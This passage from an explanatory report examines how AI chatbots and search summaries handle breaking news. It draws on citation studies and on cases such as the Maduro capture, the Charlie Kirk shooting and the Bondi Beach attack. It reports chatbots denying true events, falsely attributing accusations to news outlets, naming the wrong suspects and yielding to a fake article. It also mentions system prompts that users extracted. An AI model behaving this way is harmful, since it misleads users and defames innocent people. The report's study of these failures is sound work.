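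Assistants had improved in the six months since the BBC's first test. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the number of answers without a direct link fell from 25 to one. The EBU doesn't appear to have run a newer round, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July 2026. Newer evidence comes from *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of those questions. Many of the answers were reliable, but the models were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

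Tracing a copied report to its origin is a separate skill. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of a similar skill, run in early 2025 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

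The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

Few people use a chatbot this way, the researchers ran each query only once, and the tools they tested are nearly two years old. The test is still relevant, because a system that can't find where a paragraph first appeared will have trouble detecting that five articles took it from the same source.

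### Whether cited pages support the claims

An attribution is useless if the cited page doesn't contain the claim. Stanford HAI describes an early study of four AI search engines in which about half of the statements had no supporting citation, and only about 75% of the citations supported their statement. Research in 2026 focused on Google's AI Overviews, and its results seem at first to contradict each other.

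For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. The searches returned 7,583 overviews, from which they extracted 98,020 claims. A language model compared each claim with the text of every page its overview cited and judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

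The true rate may be lower, since the researchers couldn't read the linked social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues found much weaker support in September 2026. They put 3,611 health questions to Google and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. An overview's accuracy, measured against doctors' criteria, was unrelated to how well its citations supported it.

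Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews on 1,609 short factual questions. About 91% of the overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that the question set, which OpenAI developed, contains errors.

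| Study | What it counted | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Single claims, checked against all the pages in the overview | 89% |
| Xu and colleagues | Whole overviews in which every claim had support | 42% |
| Oumi | Whole overviews that were right and in which every claim had support | 39% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Statements with a citation | 57% |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether errors are counted by claim or by overview. Overviews in the trending-search study had about 13 claims each, so even a small error rate per claim leaves many overviews with at least one unsupported claim. That study and Oumi's have nearly the same results when errors are counted by overview.

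The health result is harder to explain. Health claims were the best supported in the trending-search study, at 95%, so the subject can't be the reason. Agnoli and colleagues used much longer questions (a median of 31 words) and judged whole statements, which can fail because of one unsupported detail. Their automatic checker also tended to miss support that human readers found, although the 56.7% figure is corrected for this.

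The trending searches are the closest of the three sets to breaking news, but half of them were about sport, and Google withholds overviews on many fast-changing topics. Only 48% of claims in that study's climate category had support, mostly because they were about the weather and the forecast pages had changed before the researchers read them. Google may well have reported the forecasts correctly. A live page about an attack can change in the same way. If it gives a different death toll an hour later, the user can't tell whether the assistant misread it. Stating the time and the source's wording in the answer makes this confusion less likely.

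### Presenting reports that disagree

An assistant must notice that reports disagree before it can say which ones do. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's answer into single claims and, for each claim, labels each source document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. On 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90% of the conflicts and correctly identified 98% of the claims without one. Models are evidently good at noticing disagreement when a program makes them compare one claim with one document at a time.

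They seem worse at conveying it. The researchers gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for short reports. With no special instructions, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports stated something that one document supported and another contradicted. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute information and point out conflicts lowered the share only to 50%. For Qwen3-32B, the same instructions raised it from 54% to 56%.

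The poor result for attribution may be due to the measure. It can split "one outlet reports 4 dead and another reports 7" into two claims, each contradicted by the other outlet. A model that followed the instructions perfectly could then score worse than one that wrote a vague summary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The questions were also about long-running controversies, not events.

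In a more encouraging experiment, four models were told which of their claims conflicted and then answered again. Their accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. But one model first answered correctly that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and only importing and selling it are banned, then switched to a wrong answer after the feedback. Its reason was that four authoritative documents contradicted its original answer. An assistant would make the same mistake if it concluded that there were two gunmen because the five articles reported it.

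### Rumours with a source

Attribution can give a rumour more credit than it deserves. "Witnesses report a second gunman" is true and sounds responsible, but it may spread the claim to thousands of people who hadn't heard it. Propagandists can exploit this, because once officials make a false claim in public, it is accurate to report that "officials say" it. In the monastery case, an answer that gave Russia's accusation against Ukraine as much space as the denial would have attributed both correctly and still badly misled readers.

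A full attribution removes some of this danger because it includes how the speaker knows, which for a rumour is usually unknown. For example, attributing a report of a second gunman to "one witness, whom five outlets quote" gives the user a roughly accurate sense of how likely it is. The assistant should leave out a claim that has no identifiable speaker and no stated basis, unless the user asks about it or it bears on someone's safety.

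The assistant must also weigh sources openly. Yle noticed that the assistants in the EBU study presented social media posts and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without indicating that they differed in credibility. An assistant that reports who says what still has to judge who is worth quoting, though the user can at least see the result of that judgement.

### Sources an assistant can't open

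An assistant can't fully attribute a claim if it can't read the original report. Many publishers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and others sell access to particular companies. In the Tow Center's test, USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, and ChatGPT instead cited a copy of the USA Today article on Yahoo News. Radio-Canada, whose parent company is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, found that 58% of the 108 sources it counted in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia.

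Licensing deals didn't ensure proper attribution, at least in early 2025. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had an agreement with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the paper and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten Texas Tribune articles, despite Perplexity's partnership with the Tribune.

Republished articles make circular reporting harder to detect. But a good copy usually keeps the names of the original outlet and the person it quotes, so an assistant can credit both and say that it read a republished version.

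Failing to find a source is more dangerous when an assistant concludes that the source said nothing. Several broadcasters in the EBU study found that assistants wrongly claimed the broadcasters had published nothing on a subject. Perplexity found nothing in the Georgian broadcaster's coverage about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. After an attack, an assistant can safely say "police haven't named anyone" only if it has read the police's latest statement. Otherwise it should say "I found no police statement naming anyone".

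### "According to posts"

Attributing an accusation to social media users protects the accused man no better than hedging it does. "According to posts on X, he did it" is accurate and easy to check, but it still spreads his name.

The Boston case suggests that attribution can even make an accusation spread faster. The false rumour about Sunil Tripathi began to spread quickly when somebody attributed it to the Boston police. Most of the outlets that wrongly named Ryan Lanza after Sandy Hook also gave a source.

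Courts may not accept attribution as a defence either. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, a Munich court found Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, although Google argued that it warns users about errors and that they can check the answers themselves. The ruling suggests that giving readers the means to check a claim doesn't transfer all the responsibility to them, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant would be liable for accurately reporting somebody else's accusation.

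An assistant should withhold the name until police or prosecutors give it on the record. Attribution is then useful again, because the assistant can say "Police have named him as a suspect" without claiming that he did it, and the statement stays true if a court later acquits him.

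## The case for searching and answering directly

People who favour searching and answering directly want to prevent wrong answers, while the other three approaches withhold them, qualify them or credit them to somebody else. Most wrong answers about current news start with a failed search, so better searching should do more good than extra caution.

The best evidence for this comes from Suzgun and colleagues. In their study, chatbots got 11.9% of questions wrong, and in about 70% of those cases they had found nothing useful or the wrong page. If better retrieval had prevented all the errors that followed a failed search, the error rate would have been about 3.4%. The real gain would be smaller because a model can still misread the right page.

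Searching can produce more right answers than caution, which only withholds wrong ones. Without search, the best of the chatbots got 61% of the US and Canadian questions right, so if it had withheld every wrong answer, it would still have left 39% unanswered. With search, the same chatbots got 89–97% right.

On this view, an assistant should search whenever a question might concern a recent event, keep looking until it finds the report closest to the facts, and then state the best current answer plainly. This approach suits most news questions. Someone who asks which city will host the next round of peace talks wants the name of the city, and a list of who reported it would distract from the answer.

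### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US helicopters flew over Caracas amid explosions at about 2 a.m. local time on 3 January 2026. A few hours later, Donald Trump announced that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out of the country. The US attorney general, Pam Bondi, then posted that Maduro and his wife had been indicted in New York. Wired reported this sequence in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

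Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, about eight hours after the raid began, Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the search product Perplexity. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results at length. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", said that Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had confused the user. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise.

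Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Both must have searched, because the raid was only hours old and could not have been in any model's training data.

ChatGPT and Perplexity had failed in the same way after the Butler shooting eighteen months earlier. This time they also explained why users might believe the reports. They told people who had just read a true report that it was probably fake, which is worse than telling them nothing.

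When Wired asked four chatbots "Why did the US capture Maduro?", two wrongly rejected the premise. Six months later, NPR asked six chatbots "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", and all of them rightly rejected the premise. Both questions take a startling event for granted, and their wording doesn't show which premise is true. A model has to search, because if it relies on what seems plausible, it will sometimes reject a true premise.

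This was an easy case for search, though, because two senior officials had announced the capture on the record and an assistant only had to find their statements. Even that morning, the details were harder to verify. Viral photographs showed Maduro under guard at an airfield, but the US government had released no official picture of him in custody. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes how fact-checkers used a watermark detector to show that some of the images came from Google's AI tools. An assistant that searched could report the capture correctly and still include a fake photograph of it.

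### A product defect

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because of the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in search routing rather than in the model's old training data.

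Companies don't run a search for every question because searching uses computing power and makes users wait. But OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic advertise live search as the remedy for old training data, so the Tow Center argues that failing to search on a plain question about current events is a "product defect". Wired advised people to remember that chatbots may be out of date. The Tow Center objects that this advice makes users responsible for signals they can't see.

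Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center interprets this to mean that something about the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have relied on stale data. If so, a filter meant to save money on suspicious traffic caught an ordinary question about the biggest story of the day. Such a filter may be especially likely to flag questions about breaking news, because a real event can look implausible and thousands of people may suddenly type nearly the same thing.

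A single repeat two days later is weak evidence. By then far more pages about the raid existed, and OpenAI could have adjusted the routing. Slashdot commenters said ChatGPT was giving up-to-date answers by the afternoon of the raid. That would narrow the gap to a few hours, but nobody checked their claims. Whatever changed, ChatGPT could evidently give the right answer once it searched, which supports the Tow Center's main point.

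A company could require its chatbot to run one search before telling anyone that a recent event did not happen, without requiring a search for every question. Few replies contain such a denial, so the rule would add few searches, and it would probably have prevented both mistakes about Maduro.

### Anthropic's instructions

Anthropic's published prompts mostly cover what Claude should do when it can't search. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean page with the 1 September prompt in English, puts the knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026. Anthropic still tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check, and to warn that its knowledge may be out of date. When Claude gives a name, figure or fact it can't verify, it should say so right there, and when it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know.

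The rule against denying is a useful fallback for this view when search is off. A chatbot that followed it would have told Wired that it couldn't know whether the United States had captured Maduro. That answer is much less helpful than the right one, but the chatbot wouldn't have called true news misinformation.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page in Indonesian, includes a newer prompt for a different model, dated 9 November. This prompt has an earlier cutoff, the end of May, and nearly the same paragraph, without the sentences about unverified names and figures. On 12 June 2026, after that cutoff, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Anthropic added a notice to the prompt telling Claude not to deny that the suspension happened, and to look for newer information when it can search. Anthropic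 presumably expected that the model might otherwise deny it, as ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro.

The Opus 5 prompt also has an unusually exact rule for when a parent asks how much over-the-counter medicine to give a child. Claude should search for the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should give no number from memory and refer the parent to the packaging, a pharmacist or a doctor. A careful supporter of direct answers would want an assistant to do much the same after an attack: look for the most authoritative page, answer from it, and give no figure if the search fails. But the best available page about a shooting may be wrong, whereas a medicine label is already settled when Claude reads it.

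Anthropic doesn't publish the rules that apply when Claude searches. According to Fable 5.1's description of its prompt, quoted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), the app adds the guidelines on web search and citation in separate blocks when those features are on. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits what Anthropic has and hasn't published.

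Users have extracted unofficial copies of what they say are the missing parts. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares two of them. The older copy sets one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The newer one replaces these numbers with an instruction to use only as many calls as a good answer needs. Breunig suggests that Claude may have followed the numbers too literally.

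If the copies are genuine, the change matters for breaking news. "How many are dead?" looks like a request for a single fact, so the old rule would have allowed one search. In the station example, that search could return "at least 4" or 7, depending on which page ranked first. Another anonymous copy, in Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, has a rule headed "search_first" that requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. A rule like that would have required a search before answering the Maduro question.

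Companies differ in what they tell their models about time. Suzgun and colleagues quote a November 2025 version of the prompt that xAI has published for Grok. It tells Grok that its knowledge is "continuously updated" with no strict cutoff, and not to shy away from deeper and wider searches of posts on X, including for fast-moving events. These instructions encourage searching but give the model no reason to treat its memory as possibly outdated when a search doesn't run. Suzgun and colleagues decline to say whether such instructions caused any of the differences they measured, because the models and search engines differ too.

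### A short answer about the station

An assistant can search and answer directly but do it badly. A careless one would search once, using the user's own words, and read the first page it found. It might then reply that 7 people are dead and name the man whom social media users have accused.

A careful one would run several searches. It would look for the latest police statement, find the earliest version of each death toll, and open the articles about two gunmen to see whom they quote. Ninety minutes after the shooting, it might reply:

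> "At least 4 people are dead. Neither police nor any news organisation has named an attacker. If you're near the station, keep away until police say it's safe."

This is the shortest of the four answers, and a frightened person can read it in a few seconds. Nothing in it turns out to be false the next day. But the assistant didn't tell the user that it preferred the hospital's count to the unsourced one and ignored the social media posts. Somebody who later sees "7 dead" elsewhere won't know why the numbers differ.

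The user didn't ask how many gunmen there were, which would have been a harder question. Under the earlier assumptions about the five articles and one witness, the chance that there were two gunmen rather than one was 56%. An assistant that had to give its single best answer would say "two" and be wrong. A sensible supporter of searching and answering directly would have the assistant say that nobody knows yet, which is also a direct answer. More searching can show the assistant that a fact is unsettled, but it can't find a fact that nobody has established.

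Searching and answering directly works best once the police have reported. The assistant can then say that one gunman killed 5 people and leave out the early confusion. Continuing to hedge or list rival accounts would make the answer less useful and probably less clear.

### How well chatbots answer after searching

The six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested averaged 88% accuracy, but their error rates varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash made an error on about one question in 22, and GPT-5 on about one in seven. Four of the six also answered questions that had been altered to contain a false assumption.

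| Chatbot | Ordinary questions right | Altered questions right | False premises it pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The scores on ordinary questions are a large improvement over earlier results. In 2022 the best search-based systems scored roughly 60% on RealTimeQA, a test built from weekly news quizzes, and by 2024 the leaders had reached the low 80s. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the newer one is harder in one respect because its questions came from articles published the same day. The gap of less than a point between Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 means little because Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions.

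The chatbots' scores fell by an average of 16 to 17 points when they had to answer in their own words, but the drop varied widely, from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini.

Multiple-choice options can help a model answer correctly even when its search is weak. After the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, GPT-5 was asked for the province's rate of gun licences. It didn't find the figure, so it divided a number of licences by an old population estimate, got about 6,050 per 100,000 people, and chose the nearest option, 6,240, which was correct. Without the options, it would have had to report its own estimate.

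For the scores without options, the AI graders marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong. If a chatbot scored 70%, the other 30% of its replies may therefore include admissions that its search had failed, which most people would prefer to an invented number. The published scores don't separate these admissions from false answers. Kalai and colleagues proposed the opposite kind of marking scheme, and a developer who trained a model on the graders' scheme would teach it to guess.

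### Wrong answers that look well sourced

When the chatbots found the right page, they nearly always took the right answer from it. Suzgun and colleagues call many of the remaining errors "smart wrong", because the answer fits a real page about a closely related fact. A chatbot might report crude oil imports when asked about all imports, or the number of men at a tournament when asked for the total.

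Gemini 3 Pro made one such error when asked when a town councillor learned that his wife was safe after the attack in Tumbler Ridge. The BBC reported that he heard nothing until after 5 p.m., but Gemini didn't find that detail. It found that the school had gone into lockdown at about 1:20 p.m. and that the lockdown had lasted more than two hours, and it inferred that he had heard at about 3:30. The inference was sensible, but the answer was at least an hour and a half too early.

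The other question was how many of the nine dead were children. GPT-5 replied with only one sentence, which gave the number as five and linked to People magazine. The BBC had reported six. GPT-5 may have found an earlier count or a page that counted differently, but it didn't tell the user that another number existed. The direct approach failed badly here, because the user got a wrong number stated confidently and backed by a link.

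Claude made a different kind of mistake about a television show's budget. Its search returned two pages that gave the budget as less than 5 million Canadian dollars an episode and one that gave "about $3.6 million". Claude chose C$3.6 million because it was the most specific figure. The BBC had reported less than C$5 million, which it converted to US$3.6 million, so Claude had probably taken the US dollar figure and labeled it as Canadian dollars.

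Preferring specific figures is dangerous in breaking news, because careless sources tend to be more precise than careful ones early on. In the station example, "7 dead" is more specific than "at least 4 dead", and a named man is more specific than "police have not identified anyone". An assistant looking for the single best answer should check how each source got its information before favoring the more specific report.

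Better search would also help some people more than others. Accuracy was 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 89–91% on the rest. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy by only about 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 in the US and Canada. Hindi coverage leaned towards local stories, which were harder in every language, but that explains only part of the gap. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the results towards English pages. Someone searching from India might get better answers, but for now the argument for search over caution is weaker for Hindi speakers.

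### Questions that assume something false

The altered questions were much harder for the chatbots. One question credited the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, with calculating how much of the policy plan Project 2025 the White House had carried out. The BBC had reported the figure, 53%, but attributed it to a different organisation. The options included "53%" and "insufficient information to answer". Suzgun and colleagues describe a chatbot's score on these questions as its abstention rate, so declining to answer was sometimes correct even in a test of searching.

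Noticing the false premise and answering well were partly separate skills. Claude pointed out 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, because it often spotted the problem and then chose one of the definite options anyway. Grok pointed out fewer but scored highest. The researchers think its searches often found the correct facts, so it didn't mention the error. They warn that this may not apply to other kinds of false premise, and with four chatbots the pattern is only suggestive.

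If Claude says the question contains a mistake and then gives a wrong answer, the user at least has a reason to check. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of cases, without giving such a warning. An assistant that answers directly should therefore correct a false premise in its first sentence, even if it has found the right facts.

### What counts as a right answer

The answer key was the BBC's same-day report, so the 95.6% measures how well a chatbot finds and repeats new reporting, whether or not that reporting later proved accurate.

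Such a test could reward a false answer. At 1:45 p.m. on 17 April 2013, CNN reported that police had arrested a suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing. If researchers had used that report to write a question about whether there had been an arrest, the accepted answer would have been "yes". A chatbot that answered "no" because it had found an officer denying the arrest would have been marked wrong, although it was right.

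If, to take an invented figure, a tenth of early details later proved wrong, a chatbot that matched 95.6% of them would be right about 86% of the time (0.956 × 0.9). Nobody has measured the true share for these questions. It may be far smaller, because the BBC is a careful outlet and many of the questions were about settled matters, such as the average audience of an old television drama and the date when a Turkish district became independent of its neighbour. The study is strong evidence that chatbots can look up such details within a day, but it offers little evidence of how they would handle a death toll in the first 90 minutes.

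### False stories with a fact-check

NPR's July 2026 test with NewsGuard comes closer, because it tested search on stories known to be false. Reviewers checked whether each reply opened with either a direct, accurate answer or a challenge to the misleading premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. They rated a reply a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete failure if it met none, and muddled if it met only some.

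This coding favours directness. A reply that listed who had said what before concluding that the story was false would count as muddled because of its opening. That seems reasonable when a fact-checker has already disproved the story, since many people read only the first lines, but it would be a poor way to mark answers about an event when nobody has the facts yet.

NPR then compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, using a looser standard. A chatbot's reply failed only if it did nothing to challenge the false story, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The rule for search results was generous, because one good link near the bottom was enough to pass even if nobody clicked it, but the chatbots still failed less often.

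AI summaries above the search results did worse than both the chatbots and the plain links. They debunked the false stories in most cases, but less often than the chatbots did, and they left stories unchallenged more often than the plain links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half. A plausible reason the summaries did worse than the chatbots is that a summary has to appear within a second or two of a search, while a chatbot can read several pages and search again, though NPR didn't test this.

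Searching, attributing and hedging can all fail in the same reply. When researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, it credited the claim to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published it, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated its style. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, which it repeated at the end. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that a caveat after so much disinformation helps as much as companies may think. A supporter of better search would add that checking Le Point's website would probably have exposed the fake.

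Google's objection that many of the failed answers offered useful context and links is weak, because most people don't follow links. Its objection that such questions are rare is a fair reason not to read the results as an everyday error rate. But questions about a false story may be very common on the evening it breaks, even if they are rare across a year.

The results look better than those on the altered questions in the BBC study, probably in part because the models were newer. Another likely reason is that NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of each story, and some of the stories had been circulating for months, so a good search could find pages that refuted them. No such page existed for an error that researchers had slipped into a question that day. An early false report about a shooting is more like those errors, because the denial may not exist yet. Wack's working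 paper also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

Which pages a chatbot uses seems to matter even when refutations exist. Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at similar rates, but for Claude, such sources appeared more often in replies that failed to debunk a story. This is only an association, and harder questions might lead to both the bad sources and the failures. The association is consistent with NewsGuard's explanation of why chatbots repeated more falsehoods after they stopped declining to answer.

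Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a "second whack" at the question usually gets a better response. He asks the chatbot to look at the evidence and the sources and then summarise them. Developers could make the assistant re-examine its sources in this way before it replies. After an attack, a denial can appear within minutes, so a second search may also find one that the first search missed.

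## Whether an assistant can tell that a story is unsettled

All four ways of answering fail if the assistant doesn't notice that a claim is in doubt. If it treats the report of two gunmen as established fact, it has no reason to decline, hedge, name the witness or search again. An assistant may also mistake an established fact for a rumour and withhold it, add needless warnings, or tell the user that it is false, as ChatGPT did after the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

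The assistant has to judge each claim separately, because a story is rarely unsettled in every part. A few hours after an attack, the victim's death may be widely known while the attacker's identity is still unknown. In September 2025, chatbots made mistakes about both kinds of claim.

### The shooting of Charlie Kirk

A gunman shot Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, at Utah Valley University at 12:23 p.m. on 10 September 2025. President Trump announced Kirk's death at 2:40 p.m., and Utah's governor named the arrested suspect, Tyler Robinson, on the morning of 12 September, according to CBS News' *Timeline of the fatal shooting of Charlie Kirk* (2025). Between those two announcements, an assistant should have answered that Kirk was dead and that officials had not said who shot him.

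Users of the social network X can tag a chatbot in a public post and get a public reply. The day after Charlie Kirk was killed, Perplexity's account told a user that he was "still alive", according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). Grok, the chatbot built into X, described the video of the shooting as satire with added effects. According to Futurism, when a user objected that the bullet had gone through Kirk's neck, Grok replied that it was a meme video and Kirk was fine. CBS News found a dozen instances of Grok saying the day after Kirk's death that he was alive. In other posts, Grok called the FBI's reward offer a hoax and said that reports of the death "remain conflicting".

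Reuters' *Rumors, misinformation about Charlie Kirk killing rampant on social media* (2025) describes how Perplexity's bot responded to a White House graphic confirming Kirk's death. The bot said that the graphic looked fabricated and that the White House had not confirmed the death. Grok made the same mistake with a genuine statement from Turning Point USA, the student group that Kirk founded.

Grok gave confident answers about the suspect's identity when nobody could yet know it. CBS News found ten posts in which it named the wrong suspect before officials had released a name. NewsGuard recorded one reply stating that "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" identified a Utah Democrat as the alleged suspect. None of the three had reported that. The man it named was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto and was in Toronto at the time.

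*Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) cites a New York Times report that the rumour about the banker may have started with an X account impersonating a Fox affiliate. It also identifies a post with more than 992,000 views that credited the accusation to Fox News. Grok may have picked up part of its attribution from posts like this. An assistant that attributes a claim to a news outlet can still pass on a lie if it doesn't check that the outlet made the claim.

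Google's AI Overviews made a similar error. Late on the day after the shooting, CBS News searched for the name of the last person to ask Kirk a question, and the summary wrongly identified him as the FBI's person of interest. The error was gone by the next morning. Google withholds these summaries for some breaking-news searches, but a search for a private person's name may not look like one.

Making the chatbots more sceptical of all reports would have led to more denials of Kirk's death, while making them more trusting would have led to more false accusations. To avoid both errors, they needed to tell that Kirk's death was confirmed but his killer's identity was not.

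### The Bondi Beach attack

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. A fake news site soon credited this to "Edward Crabtree", a fictional IT professional. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) reconstructs what followed.

| Sydney time | Event |
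|---|---|
| Sunday, by 9:46 p.m. | X users share the fake article, less than three hours after the attack began |
| Monday, 12:20 a.m. | An analyst at an Australian think tank calls it AI-generated disinformation |
| 12:25 a.m. | Grok tells a user that Crabtree disarmed the gunman |
| Over the next hour or so | Grok repeats the story to several people |
| Later | Grok wavers between the two names, then calls the Crabtree story fake |
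| 4 a.m. | Grok still repeats the false story in some replies |

According to Information Age, when a user asked Grok for the "real name" of the hero, it correctly replied that he was al-Ahmed. Then another user gave it the contents of the fake article, and it switched to Crabtree. After the Kirk shooting, however, Grok had resisted a user who was right. Whether a chatbot changes its answer under pressure is therefore a poor guide to whether it can weigh evidence.

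The article should have been easy to distrust. The site's domain dated from the day of the attack and resembled the name of a real Australian outlet. The site had one other article, and its supposed writers had published nothing elsewhere. The story also described a former police commissioner as still in office. A retrieval system could automatically check a domain's age before passing a page to the model.

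Grok also misidentified images. AFP reports that Grok described the genuine video of al-Ahmed's struggle with the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and identified a photograph of al-Ahmed as one of an Israeli hostage. It described another scene from the attack as a cyclone, and acknowledged the mistake only after a user pressed it to look again.

Conspiracy theorists accused one survivor of the Bondi Beach attack of faking his injuries. Grok reportedly answered yes when asked "Does this image appear staged?" about a real photograph of him covered in blood, according to AAP FactCheck's *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*. Other users shared an AI-generated picture of a make-up artist painting blood on him, which Grok called "consistent with a real photo", according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates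 online* (2025). Full Fact identified the picture as AI-generated through a reverse image search, which detected an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools.

These cases show what kinds of mistakes chatbots make but not how often they make them. Reporters went looking for errors, and nobody counted the correct replies. Most of the examples come from Grok, whose public posts are easy to search, while a similar mistake in a private ChatGPT conversation would leave no public trace. Perplexity told CBS News that its X bot lacked recent improvements, and has since removed the bot. According to the Startup Daily article, Grok's false claims about Bondi probably did not spread far, since most of the people who prompted them seemed to want support for what they already believed.

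### Five warning signs

An assistant with web search can use at least five clues to judge whether a claim is settled: how old the oldest report is, whether reports disagree, whether officials have confirmed the claim, how many independent sources the reports trace back to, and how often the reports change. All five are useful, but each would have misled an assistant in at least one real case.

A story's age is the easiest sign to check. If the oldest report of an attack is 40 minutes old, almost every detail is provisional. But search engines can show the wrong time. The New York Times opened its live blog on the Kirk shooting 38 minutes after the shot, but X users shared a screenshot in which Google appeared to date the page 19 hours earlier. They treated it as proof that the paper had known in advance. Google told Reuters that such errors can happen when a page carries several dates or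 a different time zone, though it couldn't confirm that the screenshot was genuine. An assistant that relied on that date would have mistaken a new story for an old one. It also needs to know how old each claim is, because a name that first appears on the second day is still an early report.

Disagreement is a good sign that a story is unsettled when the people who disagree are in a position to know, but anyone can create disagreement by publishing a lie. The fake Bondi article made a well-reported fact look contested, and for a while Grok presented Crabtree and al-Ahmed as rival possibilities. If an assistant treats every conflict as a reason for doubt, hoaxers can easily make it doubt the truth.

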